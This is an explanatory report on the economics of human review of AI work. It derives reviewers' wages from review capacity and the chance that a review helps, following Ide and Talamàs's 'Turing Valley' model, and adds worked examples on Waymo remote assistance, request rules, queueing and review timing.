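# Pricing human oversight of AI: how review capacity and the chance that a review helps set reviewers' wages

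## What reviewers of machine work do, and how a market sets their wage

Companies that run AI systems employ people to handle cases the systems cannot settle alone. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has a team that does this. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a taxi that comes to a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The driving software sends a question to a person in a remote office about which lane the cones close. The person looks at live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional image built from its sensors, rewinds the recording if necessary, and answers. The person does not steer the car, and the software combines the answer with its other information and may reject it.

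Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 of these assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is roughly 34 rides for each hour an assistant was on duty. How much is that hour worth to the company, and how much of that value does the assistant receive as pay?

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, who teach at IESE Business School in Barcelona, built an economic model in *The Turing Valley* (2024) in which a person's wage depends on how many requests they can handle and how often their help succeeds. Their reasoning rests on ordinary wage economics, an older theory of how experts and juniors divide work, and a particular picture of what the person does. In this report, a machine request is a case that an AI system passes to a person, and a reviewer is the person who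 receives it, whether the job is to solve, correct, approve or stop something.

### Three kinds of request

Review is one part of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. By this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. The definition also covers a developer who watches a system's accuracy drift over many cases and then retrains it. Reviewers have the narrower job of checking single cases, each of which takes some of their time, so one can ask what reviewing one more case is worth.

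Cases reach reviewers by different routes. In the cone example, the software detects that the machine has failed or has reached the limit of what it can do. Gaube and colleagues call oversight in which people take over at that point "handover". Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously, so a case reaches them only if the car requests help. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes the same arrangement, although it relies on the company's own blog post and letter to Senator Edward Markey.

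Other requests are for permission. The machine may be able to act, but a rule requires a person to approve first. A 2026 report by Senator Markey's office on seven companies with driverless vehicles says that remote assistants provide approvals as well as clarifications. One of Waymo's examples comes close to this kind of request. A truck blocks a narrow street, and a remote assistant gives the car guidance for making more room. The assistant contributes authority as much as knowledge, because the driving software has traditionally kept out of private driveways.

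Finally, an employer may have a person check a sample of finished work in which the machine flagged no problem. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and a senior radiologist audits the resulting decisions. They call this error detection. The radiologist has to notice that something is wrong before deciding whether to override a decision. Nothing marks a case as a failure, and if the tool is good, most cases in the sample will be fine.

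The basic model of Ide and Talamàs covers only the requests that follow a failure. In the model, a machine attempts a problem and either produces one unit of output or fails, produces nothing and passes the problem to a person. Only failures reach the person, and all of them do, so no wrong answer goes undetected. Failures also cause no damage, so the worst possible result is zero. A reviewer who refuses permission for a harmful action, or who finds the bleeding that the tool missed, may prevent a large loss, but the model doesn't include such losses. It also doesn't fit sampling, where the employer decides how many finished cases to check, because in the model the machine's failure rate determines the number of requests. An estimate for permission or sampling work therefore needs terms that the basic model lacks.

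### Why pay follows the value of one more person

A competitive wage is the wage that results when many employers bid for the same people and none is big enough to dictate terms. Suppose ten machines complete 70 tasks an hour alone and 90 with one reviewer, and each completed task brings in one dollar. The reviewer adds 20 tasks, or $20, an hour. Economists call this the reviewer's marginal product, which is the extra output from adding one more person while everything else stays the same. If an employer pays the reviewer $12 an hour, a rival can offer $13 and still gain $7. The bidding stops at about $20, because any employer who pays more loses money on the hire.

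Output per person in this example is 90 tasks, far more than the 20 that the reviewer adds. It does not directly affect the wage, because the other 70 tasks would have been completed without the reviewer and no employer will pay the reviewer for them. The difference between output per person and what the reviewer adds matters most when the machines change. Suppose an upgrade lets the ten machines complete 85 tasks alone and 95 with the reviewer. The reviewer now adds only 10 tasks, so the most that any employer will offer falls from $20 to $10, even though output per person has risen from 90 to 95 and an outside observer would say that the reviewer has become more productive.

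The numbers are invented, but the point is central to *The Turing Valley*. Ide and Talamàs take it from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argued that wages follow marginal productivity, which need not move with average productivity. A machine that raises output per reviewer therefore may not raise reviewers' pay. Someone who learned economics from the Cobb–Douglas production function, a very common textbook assumption, will tend to expect higher pay, because under that assumption a worker's marginal product is always the same fraction of average output, so the two rise together.

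Bidding also limits what firms can keep. Economists define profit as what remains after a firm has paid for everything it uses, including the rent on its machines. If any profit remains, other firms bid for the same people and machines until it is gone. Ide and Talamàs assume many identical firms with no fixed costs, so in equilibrium (the state in which nobody can gain by changing course) profit is zero and all output goes either to people as wages or to machine owners as rent. A reviewer's wage is then the value of what the reviewer and some machines produce together, minus the rent on those machines.

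Real employers of reviewers fit this picture to varying degrees. A company that spent years developing its own driving software has large fixed costs. There can also be few employers. When Senator Markey wrote to the major American operators of driverless vehicles in February 2026, he wrote to seven companies. An assistant whose experience is specific to driverless cars has few potential employers, so their wage can stay below their marginal product.

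How far below depends on the reviewer's outside option, which is what they could earn in the best other use of their time. If the reviewer in the example could make $14 an hour driving a delivery van, no offer under $14 will attract them. In the model, the alternative is independent production, where a person takes on problems alone and earns the value of those they solve. For real reviewers, the alternative is whatever job is available nearby. Axios reports that some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, so two people who answer the same question about the same cones may have very different outside options.

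The outside option thus sets a floor on the wage, and the marginal product sets a ceiling. Where the wage falls between them depends on whether people or machines are scarce. Ide and Talamàs mostly assume that compute is abundant, meaning that there are more machines than reviewers can serve and some must work alone. Firms then compete for people, who receive the full gain from working with machines. When compute is scarce, there are too few machines to occupy everyone who could review, so people share that gain with the machines' owners.

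### Knowledge hierarchies before AI

Having a junior try first and an expert help with the rest is a much older practice than AI, and economists had a theory of it well before 2024. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, showed that a hierarchy based on knowledge is a natural way to organize a firm when it is costly to match problems with people who know how to solve them. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, extended the idea to a whole economy of people with different skills. They found that such hierarchies widen differences in knowledge and pay compared with everyone working alone.

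Law firms are the usual illustration. IESE's *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs* (2024) describes firms with several associates for each partner, where the associates handle fairly routine problems and the partners keep their time for the most important cases. A small calculation, using the version of the theory that Ide and Talamàs later adopted, shows why this pays. Let an associate be able to resolve 60% of cases alone and a partner 90%, and let the partner know everything that the associate knows. Each question from an associate takes the partner half as long as an associate spends on a case. Five associates take on five cases and get stuck, on average, on two of them. Two questions fill the partner's time exactly, so five is the right number of associates. In symbols, if *z* is the share of cases that a worker resolves alone, *c* the expert's time per question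 and *n* the number of workers, then

*c* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1,

which here is 0.5 × 5 × 0.4. The team resolves 90% of its five cases, or 4.5. If all six lawyers worked separately, they would take on six cases and resolve only 3.9.

The partner's time limits what the team can do, so another associate would add questions that nobody has time to answer. The hierarchy protects that time by keeping routine work away from the partner, a practice known as management by exception. Alfred Sloan, then the head of General Motors, said of his job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, by Garicano and Hubbard, uses data on the earnings and organization of American lawyers to estimate that hierarchical production raises the industry's output by at least 30%. The estimate comes from fitting the 2006 model to the data, so it depends on the model being accurate,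 though the patterns in the data were generally consistent with the model's main predictions.

In the example, the partner can resolve three of every four questions. The fourth takes just as much time and produces nothing. When knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it from experience and cannot write it down as rules, the associates cannot save the partner time by sending only questions the partner can answer, and the partner cannot write a manual to replace answering questions. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. For the theory of hierarchies, the important consequence is that nobody knows in advance who can solve a given problem. A worker finds out by trying it, and finds out whether the expert can solve it only by asking.

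Without tacit knowledge there would be little reason for a hierarchy. If every problem carried a label showing its difficulty, a clerk could send each one to the cheapest person able to solve it. If experts could put what they know into a manual, workers would consult it instead of asking the experts. The cones at the construction site are a fair example of a problem that can't be labeled this way or covered by a manual, since a road crew can put cones down in more ways than anyone could list beforehand.

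### Machines in the workers' place

Ide and Talamàs (2025) add AI to this theory in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. One type of firm they consider rents AI systems to do the workers' job and hires a person to help when the systems get stuck. They argue that AI can take the workers' place because it learns from examples, as people do, and so acquires knowledge that nobody has written down as rules. Unlike a person's knowledge, this knowledge can be used on every available computer at once, so a firm that wants a thousand more workers of the same ability needs only to rent the computing power. The expert's hours can't be multiplied this way, so they still limit the hierarchy, as they did when the workers were people.

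In IESE's law firm example, an AI system about as capable as an average associate effectively increases the supply of associates. Their wages fall, demand for the people who handle the hard cases rises, and the most knowledgeable associates become partners. A reviewer of machine work is in the partner's position, handling questions that come from machines.

The 2025 paper ranks all knowledge on a single scale, as the older theory did. A person can help a stuck machine only if they rank above it, so a reviewer whom the machine overtakes has nothing to contribute. *The Turing Valley* relaxes this assumption by giving knowledge two dimensions, and a problem counts as solved only when both parts of it are. Ide and Talamàs give the example of health care, which requires an accurate diagnosis and clear communication with the patient. A machine that is strong in diagnosis and a person who is good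 with patients can together treat someone whom neither could treat alone. A reviewer can therefore be worth paying even when the machine is far better at one part of the job, as long as the reviewer is still better at the other.

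## Deriving the wage from review capacity and the chance a review helps

In the August 2024 draft of *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs derive the reviewer's wage using basic arithmetic. They start from what the machine can do without help, work out how many machines one reviewer can serve and what those machines cost, and give the reviewer whatever is left.

### What the machine can do alone and with help

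A problem in the model has two parts, each with a difficulty between 0 and 1 that nobody sees in advance. People and machines have a knowledge level for each part, also between 0 and 1, and can handle a part if its difficulty is no higher than their level. In the health care example, the parts are the diagnosis and the conversation with the patient. The machine's levels here are 0.8 for diagnosis and 0.2 for conversation, and the person's are 0.5 and 0.6. The person's levels are the ones Ide and Talamàs use to draw their diagrams, and the machine's are invented for this example.

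The function *F* gives the probability that both parts of a problem fall within a given pair of levels. (Statisticians call it a cumulative distribution function.) The theory works for almost any *F*, but the simplest choice, and the one behind the diagrams, is to multiply the two levels:

*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ × *x*₂.

This means that all difficulties are equally likely, and that a patient who is hard to diagnose is no more likely than anyone else to be hard to talk to. We call the machine's pair of levels *m* and the person's *h*. Working alone, the machine succeeds with probability *F*(*m*) = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the person with probability *F*(*h*) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

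When the two work on a problem together, whichever is better at each part does that part. The resulting pair of levels is written *m* ∨ *h*, where ∨ means "take the higher level for each part". Here the pair is 0.8 for diagnosis, from the machine, and 0.6 for conversation, from the person. Together they succeed with probability *F*(*m* ∨ *h*) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is more than the sum of their separate probabilities, 0.16 and 0.30.

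Suppose 50 machines each take on one patient an hour. On average, 8 of the machines succeed alone and 42 fail. In 10 of the 42 failures, the machine can't make the diagnosis, and neither can the person, who is weaker at diagnosis. In the other 32, the machine has the right diagnosis but can't handle the conversation. The person can handle it in half of those cases, which is 16. A request for help therefore has a 16 in 42 chance of leading to a success, or 0.381, and the number of patients treated per hour rises from 8 to 24.

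The person could have treated 10 of the 16 without a machine. In the other 6, the diagnosis was too hard for the person and the conversation was too hard for the machine, so treatment required both. This is knowledge integration, where each contributes something the other lacks, so one can't calculate a reviewer's value just by testing the reviewer and the machine separately and comparing their scores.

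### How many machines one reviewer serves

A reviewer takes *c* units of time to answer a request, whether or not the help works, where one unit is the time a machine spends on one problem. The reviewer's review capacity is therefore 1/*c* requests per unit of time. For example, if a machine spends an hour on each problem and *c* = 0.5, each request takes the reviewer half an hour, so the reviewer can handle two requests an hour.

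A machine sends a request whenever it fails, which happens with probability 1 − *F*(*m*) = 0.84. One machine therefore uses up *c* × (1 − *F*(*m*)) = 0.42 hours of a reviewer's time in each hour that it runs. Dividing the reviewer's hour by this amount gives the number of machines per reviewer, *n*:

*n* = 1 / [*c* × (1 − *F*(*m*))] = 1 / 0.42 = 2.38.

The same condition fixed the number of associates per partner in the law firm, with the associate's success rate in place of the machine's. A firm can have 2.38 machines per reviewer without renting a fraction of a machine. For example, a firm with 50 machines gets 42 requests an hour, which take 21 hours to review, so it needs exactly 21 reviewers.

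The firm would pay reviewers to sit idle for part of the hour if it had fewer machines, and some requests would go unanswered if it had more, as in the law firm.

### What a machine costs to rent

The rental price of a machine comes from the same kind of bidding that sets wages. Because compute is abundant, some machines have no reviewer and work alone, and each of them completes 0.16 tasks an hour on average. Suppose the rental price were 0.10. (Prices and wages here are in completed tasks, because Ide and Talamàs set the price of one task at one.) Any firm could rent a machine, let it work alone and keep 0.06, so firms would compete for machines and push the price up. At a price of 0.20, no firm would want a machine that works alone, and the owners of the unwanted machines would have to charge less. The price settles at

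*r* = *F*(*m*) = 0.16.

A machine's owner receives what the machine could produce without a person, 0.16 tasks an hour, even if the machine works with a reviewer all day. With a reviewer, the machine helps to produce 0.48 tasks an hour, but its owner can't charge for the increase because all machines run the same AI. If one owner asks for 0.30, the firm can offer slightly more than 0.16 to the owner of a machine that is working alone.

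How many machines make compute abundant? For the machine in the example, anything above 2.38 per person is enough. Ide and Talamàs want the condition to hold for every possible machine, so they set the bar higher. They take the two extreme machines that could still have some use for a reviewer. One is perfect at the first part and equal to the person at the second, and the other is equal to the person at the first part and perfect at the second. These machines fail least often, so a single reviewer could serve the most of them. The number of machines per person in the economy must be greater than both

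1 / [*c* × (1 − *F*(1, *h*₂))] and 1 / [*c* × (1 − *F*(*h*₁, 1))].

With the person in the example, these come to 5 and 4, so more than five machines per person will do.

Ide and Talamàs (2025) give two reasons to think that machine time is in fact plentiful compared with human time in the economy as a whole. They point to two centuries of exponential growth in computing capacity, and to an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that current models take in information and produce output 10 to 100 times faster than people. These are little evidence of whether a particular employer has machines to spare. Where compute is scarce, its rental price is higher and the reviewer earns less.

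### What is left for the reviewer

Now take a firm with one reviewer and *n* machines. It completes *n* × *F*(*m* ∨ *h*) tasks, pays *n* × *F*(*m*) in rent and pays the reviewer a wage *w*. Its profit is therefore

*n* × [*F*(*m* ∨ *h*) − *F*(*m*)] − *w*.

Competition for reviewers drives profit to zero, so the wage has to equal everything before the minus sign:

*w* = *n* × [*F*(*m* ∨ *h*) − *F*(*m*)].

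In words, the reviewer earns the number of machines they serve times the improvement they bring about in each. Putting in the expression for *n* and moving 1/*c* to the front gives

*w* = (1/*c*) × [*F*(*m* ∨ *h*) − *F*(*m*)] / [1 − *F*(*m*)].

The top of the fraction is the probability that the machine fails and the person then rescues the task. The bottom is the probability that the machine fails, which is also the probability that it sends a request. Dividing one by the other gives the probability that help is useful *given that* there has been a request, which is how probability theory defines a conditional probability. So

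*w* = (1/*c*) × P(help is useful | the machine sends a request),

where the vertical bar stands for "given that". In the example the wage is 2 × 0.381 = 0.762 tasks an hour.

Simple arithmetic gives the same result. The 50 machines and 21 reviewers complete 24 tasks an hour. Rent takes 50 × 0.16 = 8 tasks, which leaves 16 for the reviewers, or 16/21 = 0.762 each. Those 16 tasks would have failed without the reviewers, so each reviewer is paid their marginal product. Output per reviewer is higher, at 24/21 = 1.143, but a third of it goes to the machines' owners.

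The wage is far below the reviewer's capacity of two requests an hour because 26 of the 42 requests concern patients whom neither the machine nor the reviewer can treat. Reviewing those 26 takes 13 of the 21 hours and rescues no one. An employer who could remove those requests would need only 8 reviewers to get the same 16 rescues.

The wage can be treated as a fee for each request. A reviewer who handles two requests an hour and earns 0.762 tasks an hour receives 0.381 of a task per request, which equals the chance that a review helps. If the answers stay as good, working faster raises the hourly wage in proportion and leaves the fee unchanged.

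### When the person would do something else

The most a firm can offer someone for reviewing is review capacity multiplied by the chance that a review helps. People in the model have two other options, and the wage equals the value of the best of the three.

One is to work alone, which in the example brings in 0.30. The other turns the arrangement upside down, so that the person takes on the problem and consults a machine when stuck. Ide and Talamàs compare this with coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, and they give the automation of customer service at Klarna, a Swedish payments company, as a case of machines that do the work themselves. One machine can advise *n*(*h*) = 1/[*c* × (1 − *F*(*h*))] people, which is 2.86 here, so each person bears only a fraction of the machine's rent. The person's wage is then

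*F*(*m* ∨ *h*) − *F*(*m*)/*n*(*h*) = 0.48 − 0.16/2.86 = 0.424.

Review pays 0.762, so everyone in the example becomes a reviewer, but with some other machines they would not. A machine with levels of 0.4 and 0.5, slightly behind the person on both parts, succeeds on 20% of tasks alone and on 30% with the person's help, so only one request in eight leads to a success. A reviewer of such machines would earn 0.25, less than the 0.30 from working alone. If the machine's levels are 0.8 and 0.9, ahead of the person on both parts, a reviewer can never help, so review pays nothing. The person earns more by working first and then consulting the machine, which pays 0.468.

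Review is better than working alone only if the chance that a review helps exceeds *c* × *F*(*h*), which is 0.15 in the example, or about one request in seven. The threshold is low because answering a request takes half as long as taking on a whole problem. If the two took equally long, a reviewer would have to help with 30% of requests before review became worthwhile.

### Requests that do not follow a failure

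The derivation also applies, with one substitution, to requests for approval and to checks on samples of finished work, as long as a review never turns a success into a failure.

Let *q* be the request rate, the share of a machine's tasks that produce a request for whatever reason. It takes the place of 1 − *F*(*m*) in the earlier formula, so one reviewer serves 1/(*c* × *q*) machines. Each machine completes additional tasks at a rate equal to the request rate times the chance that a review helps. The rent is still *F*(*m*), because somewhere there are still machines that work alone. The wage is the number of machines times the extra output from each:

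*w* = [1/(*c* × *q*)] × *q* × P(help is useful | request) = (1/*c*) × P(help is useful | request).

The request rate cancels out of the wage. If each machine sends requests twice as often, a reviewer can serve only half as many machines, so the total number of requests stays the same. The wage depends on how many requests a reviewer can handle in an hour and how many of those are worth answering.

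Suppose each machine sends a request after every failure and also on half of the tasks it would have completed correctly. The 50 machines then produce 46 requests an hour instead of 42, and the firm needs 23 reviewers. Reviewing the four additional requests rescues no tasks, because the machines would have completed those tasks correctly anyway. The same 16 rescues are now divided among 23 reviewers, so the wage falls from 0.762 to 0.696. The following table gives the same calculation for some other rules.

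| When the machine sends a request | Requests per hour from 50 machines | Reviewers needed | Tasks rescued per hour | Chance a review helps | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every failure | 42 | 21 | 16 | 0.381 | 0.762 |
| After every failure and on half of successes | 46 | 23 | 16 | 0.348 | 0.696 |
| On every task | 50 | 25 | 16 | 0.320 | 0.640 |
| After half of failures, at random | 21 | 10.5 | 8 | 0.381 | 0.762 |
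| Only when the reviewer can help | 16 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 2 |

Sending every task to the reviewer lowers the wage by only 16%, because this machine fails so often that most of the requests would have arrived anyway. For a machine that succeeds on 99% of its tasks, sending every task to a person would produce a hundred times as many requests as sending only the failures, and the chance that a review helps would fall to a hundredth of its previous value. Few people would accept the resulting wage if they could earn anything elsewhere.

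The fourth row shows a problem that the reviewer's pay, speed and success rate would not reveal. If the machine misses half of its failures at random, each reviewer serves twice as many machines and earns the same wage, but the employer's 50 machines complete 16 tasks an hour instead of 24.

The last row shows the limit the wage would reach if a machine could identify which of its failures the reviewer can fix. The wage would rise from 0.762 to 2, the reviewer's full capacity. Tacit knowledge makes this impossible, because a machine, as Ide and Talamàs describe it, can detect whether it is able to solve a problem but not how difficult each of the two parts is. Because machines can't sort their own failures, the reviewer's wage is 1.238 tasks an hour lower.

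If reviews sometimes do harm, the chance of harm has to come off. Return to the machine that also sends requests on half of its successes, and suppose that the reviewers wrongly overturn one of those four correct answers. The net gain is 15 tasks instead of 16, and the wage falls from 0.696 to 0.652. More generally,

*w* = (1/*c*) × [P(review helps | request) − P(review harms | request)].

The harm term is zero when requests come only after failures, because a review then has no correct result to spoil. It becomes important under approval rules, where most of the cases the reviewer sees may already be correct.

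### Why a later version leaves out review capacity

In the January 2026 draft of *The Turing Valley*, *c* is a number between 0 and 1. In the July 2026 revision, Ide and Talamàs set it to 1, so answering a request takes as long as working on a problem. Since 1/*c* is then also 1, a reviewer's wage equals the probability that help is useful. In the example, the 50 machines would need 42 reviewers instead of 21 to rescue the same 16 tasks, so the wage would be 0.381.

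The paper is about whether a given improvement in AI raises or lowers pay. For reviewers, *c* multiplies the wage by the same number before and after the improvement, so it doesn't affect the answer and can be dropped to shorten the algebra.

Setting *c* to 1 also removes one of the two reasons for putting people and machines in the same firm, which is that experts can help with more jobs by answering questions than they could do themselves. That reason justified the law firm's hierarchy. With *c* = 1, a person who is ahead of the machine on both parts always earns more by working alone, and a person who is behind on both gains nothing from having the machine as an adviser. Knowledge integration is then the only remaining reason to cooperate, and isolating it is probably much of the purpose of setting *c* to 1.

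The same simplification doesn't work for estimating an actual wage. If a remote assistant takes one minute to answer a question about a twenty-minute trip, *c* is 0.05 and the assistant can handle twenty requests in the time of one trip. Using the July 2026 formula as an hourly wage would give a result twenty times too low. It is safer to treat the probability as a fee per request and multiply it by the number of requests.

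### What the derivation takes for granted

Some of the formula's assumptions simplify the algebra and could be relaxed without much trouble, but others determine the answer.

- All people have the same knowledge, and so do all machines. For machines, Ide and Talamàs argue that this is close to the truth, because copying a model costs almost nothing and firms will tend to run the best one. For people it is plainly false, and reviewers of unequal skill would earn different wages.

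- Every success is worth one unit and every failure is worth zero. There are no partly useful answers, no tasks that matter more than others and no disasters. The price of a task also stays the same however many tasks the economy completes.

- Each request takes the same amount of time. In practice a reviewer might dismiss a hopeless case in seconds and spend an hour on one that can be saved, or approve a correct answer faster than they could repair a wrong one.

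- There are no queues. The 50 machines produce 42 requests an hour only on average, and will produce 45 in some hours and 39 in others. Reviewers who are busy every minute can't absorb the bad hours. If the employer keeps them free for a fifth of the time so that requests don't have to wait, capacity falls from 2 to 1.6 and the wage from 0.762 to 0.61.

- The machine detects all of its failures and sends a request after each. The extension to other request rules does away with this assumption, but it still needs someone to find out how often a review helps under the rule actually in use.

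- Reviews never do harm, or else the estimate includes a deduction for the harm they do.

- The person and the machine can combine partial solutions. In the January 2026 draft, Ide and Talamàs call this superadditive communication and contrast it with additive communication, where the person has to solve the whole problem or is no help. With additive communication the reviewers in the example rescue 10 tasks instead of 16, and the wage is 0.476.

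- Many firms compete, and they have no fixed costs. Firms also take the AI as given. The compute in the model is what it takes to run a trained system, so the cost of training it appears nowhere.

- People care only about their expected income and work the same hours at any wage. They demand nothing extra for night shifts, for boredom or for being the one who gets the blame when something goes wrong.

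- Firms have at most two layers. This costs nothing here, because a second reviewer with the same knowledge as the first could not solve anything that the first had failed to solve.

The rental price also depends on machines being allowed to work without a reviewer. If a law required a person to approve every task before it counted, a machine without a reviewer would produce nothing. If there were also more machines than reviewers could serve, owners would undercut each other until the rent reached zero. In the example, 25 reviewers approve the work of 50 machines and 24 tasks succeed. With no rent to pay, the reviewers' wage is 24/25, or 0.96, compared with 0.64 when a single firm chooses to have everything reviewed and machines elsewhere still work alone. Reviewers earn more because the law removes what owners could earn from unreviewed machines, not because the reviewers are better at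 their job. The economy loses the output of every machine left idle.

Ide and Talamàs (2025) find a related effect for AI that can give advice but can't take on work itself, whether for technical reasons or because regulators forbid it. Owners of such AI give up less by letting people use it, so the least knowledgeable people keep a larger share of the gains, although total output is lower than if the AI could also work alone. An estimate of what a reviewer is worth therefore has to start with whether the AI may legally act without approval. If it may, the reviewer's pay comes from the tasks they rescue; otherwise, it comes from all the tasks they approve that succeed.

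## Measuring how many requests one person can review

The wage formula takes review capacity, 1/*c*, as given. An employer has to measure it by timing reviewers at work, and the result depends heavily on when the timing starts and stops.

### What to time

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for designing software around AI agents (programs that plan and act by themselves), breaks a review into steps. The software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes the action. The reviewer has to read the context, decide, carry out whatever the decision requires and record it. If the request interrupted other work, they also need time to work out where they left off.

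Suppose reading in takes two minutes, deciding takes three, and acting, recording and recovering take one each. The request then takes eight minutes in total, so the reviewer can handle 60/8 = 7.5 requests an hour. An employer who timed only the decision would expect 60/3 = 20.

Review capacity should be calculated from the average time per request, which is total reviewing time divided by the number of requests. If nine requests take four minutes each and the tenth takes 44, the average is eight minutes, although a reviewer asked how long a request takes would probably say four. Uneven times are normal when the work depends on what the reviewer finds. Anthropic, for example, uses six outside security firms to check software flaws that its Claude models report. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the firms reproduce each flaw, judge whether it is real and how severe it is, and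 write a report if they confirm it. The average time therefore depends on the share of reported flaws that are real.

The number of machines one reviewer can serve also depends on the length of the machines' tasks and the request rate. If each task takes a machine 20 minutes and one task in ten produces a request, a machine does three tasks an hour and sends 0.3 requests. At 8 minutes per request, that takes 2.4 minutes of the reviewer's time, so one reviewer can serve 60/2.4 = 25 machines. With *c* = 8/20 = 0.4, the earlier formula also gives 1/(0.4 × 0.1) = 25.

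### Work that a log of requests misses

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise AI agents that write code. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers talked most about checking finished code, but they also did a good deal of work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete and worked out a plan with it. They split large jobs into small pieces to make the results easier to check. They rarely watched an agent while it ran.

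This preparation doesn't begin with a request, so a log of requests leaves it out. If it takes one hour of an eight-hour shift, the reviewer in the example can oversee about 22 machines instead of 25. The developers prepared partly to reduce later reviewing and repairs, so cutting the preparation might make each request take longer.

They also reviewed the same work more than once. After asking an agent to fix a problem, they felt they had to reread all the code, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. Suppose each review has a one in four chance of leading to another full review. The average case then needs 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 reviews and takes 10.7 minutes instead of eight, so one person can serve about 19 machines.

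To keep up, the developers took shortcuts. Some accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, read the agent's plan instead of examining its work closely, or skimmed. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming tools it was using. Their care also varied with the job. One developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. An employer who measures the time per request therefore also needs to know how carefully the requests were reviewed. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure review times or error rates. Their participants mostly gave agents small tasks, so reviewing longer tasks may involve more monitoring and reading.

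### Waiting for a reviewer

With 25 machines, the reviewer in the example is busy every minute, so when requests bunch together some have to wait.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait in a simple case where one reviewer takes requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, at a steady average rate. Review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). Utilization, written ρ, is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

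Let *W* be the average wait, counted in average review times. Each request ahead in the line takes one review time on average, so a new request must find *W* requests ahead of it on average, including the one under review. (With exponential times, a review already under way needs as much further time, on average, as a new one.) Each request stays for its wait plus its own review, or *W* + 1. The average number of requests present equals the rate at which they arrive times how long each stays, a rule known as Little's law. Here that is ρ × (*W* + 1), so

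*W* = ρ × (*W* + 1), which gives *W* = ρ/(1 − ρ).

At 80% utilization, the average wait is 0.8/0.2 = 4 review times, or 32 minutes in the example, where a review takes eight minutes. The following table shows the average wait at other levels of utilization.

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait, in review times | Average wait, in minutes | Requests handled per hour | Machines per reviewer |
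|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 | 3.75 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 32 | 6 | 20 |
| 90% | 9 | 72 | 6.75 | 22.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 152 | 7.1 | 23.8 |

Keeping the reviewer busy 95% of the time instead of 80% allows fewer than four more machines and lengthens the average wait from about half an hour to two and a half hours. At 100%, the line keeps growing. Usable capacity therefore depends on how long a request can wait. If the employer can accept an average wait of only eight minutes, the reviewer has to be free half of the time, and usable capacity is 3.75 requests an hour instead of 7.5. The wage the employer can afford also falls by half.

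The wait also depends on how much review times vary. The general formula multiplies ρ/(1 − ρ) by (1 + *v*)/2, where *v* is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. If every review takes exactly eight minutes, *v* is zero and the average wait at 80% utilization falls to 16 minutes. If nine in ten reviews take four minutes and the rest take 44, *v* is 2.25 and the average wait is 52 minutes. An employer could shorten the wait by sending the long cases to someone else, even if the total work stayed the same.

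Sharing a line helps much more. If ten reviewers take requests from one line and each is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is about a fifth of a review time, or 1.6 minutes in the example. A request waits only when all ten are busy, and any of them can take it once free. A large team such as Waymo's can therefore answer quickly without leaving its people free for half the day. This works only if any reviewer can take any request. If only one developer understands a piece of software, requests about it wait for that developer.

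### When the machine has to stop

The table assumes that a machine works on other tasks while its request waits. But an agent that needs permission for its next step may have nothing else to do, in which case it sits idle until the reviewer responds. Industrial engineers call this idle time "machine interference", a term from factories where one operator tends several machines.

In the example, a machine runs for 200 minutes on average between requests. If each of the 25 machines has to stop until its own request is reviewed, with the same random arrivals and review times as before, then on average about 21.4 machines are running, 2.7 are waiting and 0.9 are under review. A stopped machine sends no further requests, so the line can't grow without limit. The reviewer is busy 86% of the time and handles 6.4 requests an hour.

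Researchers who study how many robots one person can control use a similar calculation. To find this number, called fan-out, they add the time a robot can run alone to the time it needs from a person, then divide the sum by the time it needs from a person. In the example, fan-out is (200 + 8)/8 = 26. This is an upper limit because it assumes that no two robots ever need help at once.

Adding machines keeps the reviewer busier but leaves more machines idle. If machines are cheap to rent and reviewers are expensive, the employer may be better off accepting the idle machines. Idle time matters more when the delay also does harm, such as when a passenger is sitting in a stopped taxi.

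### Speed and accuracy

Reviewers can usually work faster, but they make more mistakes when they do. Evidence for this comes from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research that compared examiners' work before and after such promotions. With less time, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid. Because their mistakes tended toward approval, counting approvals per hour can overstate a reviewer's capacity.

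Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, describe the trade-off with an equation. A person who spends time *t* on an incorrect AI output corrects it with probability

1 − *e*^(−*t*).

One unit of time corrects 63% of errors, two units correct 86% and three correct 95%, so each additional unit corrects fewer errors than the one before. Each case also needs set-up time. In Qi and Wang's model, the worker spends this time defining the project before the AI starts. The time a reviewer spends reading up on a case affects the calculation in the same way.

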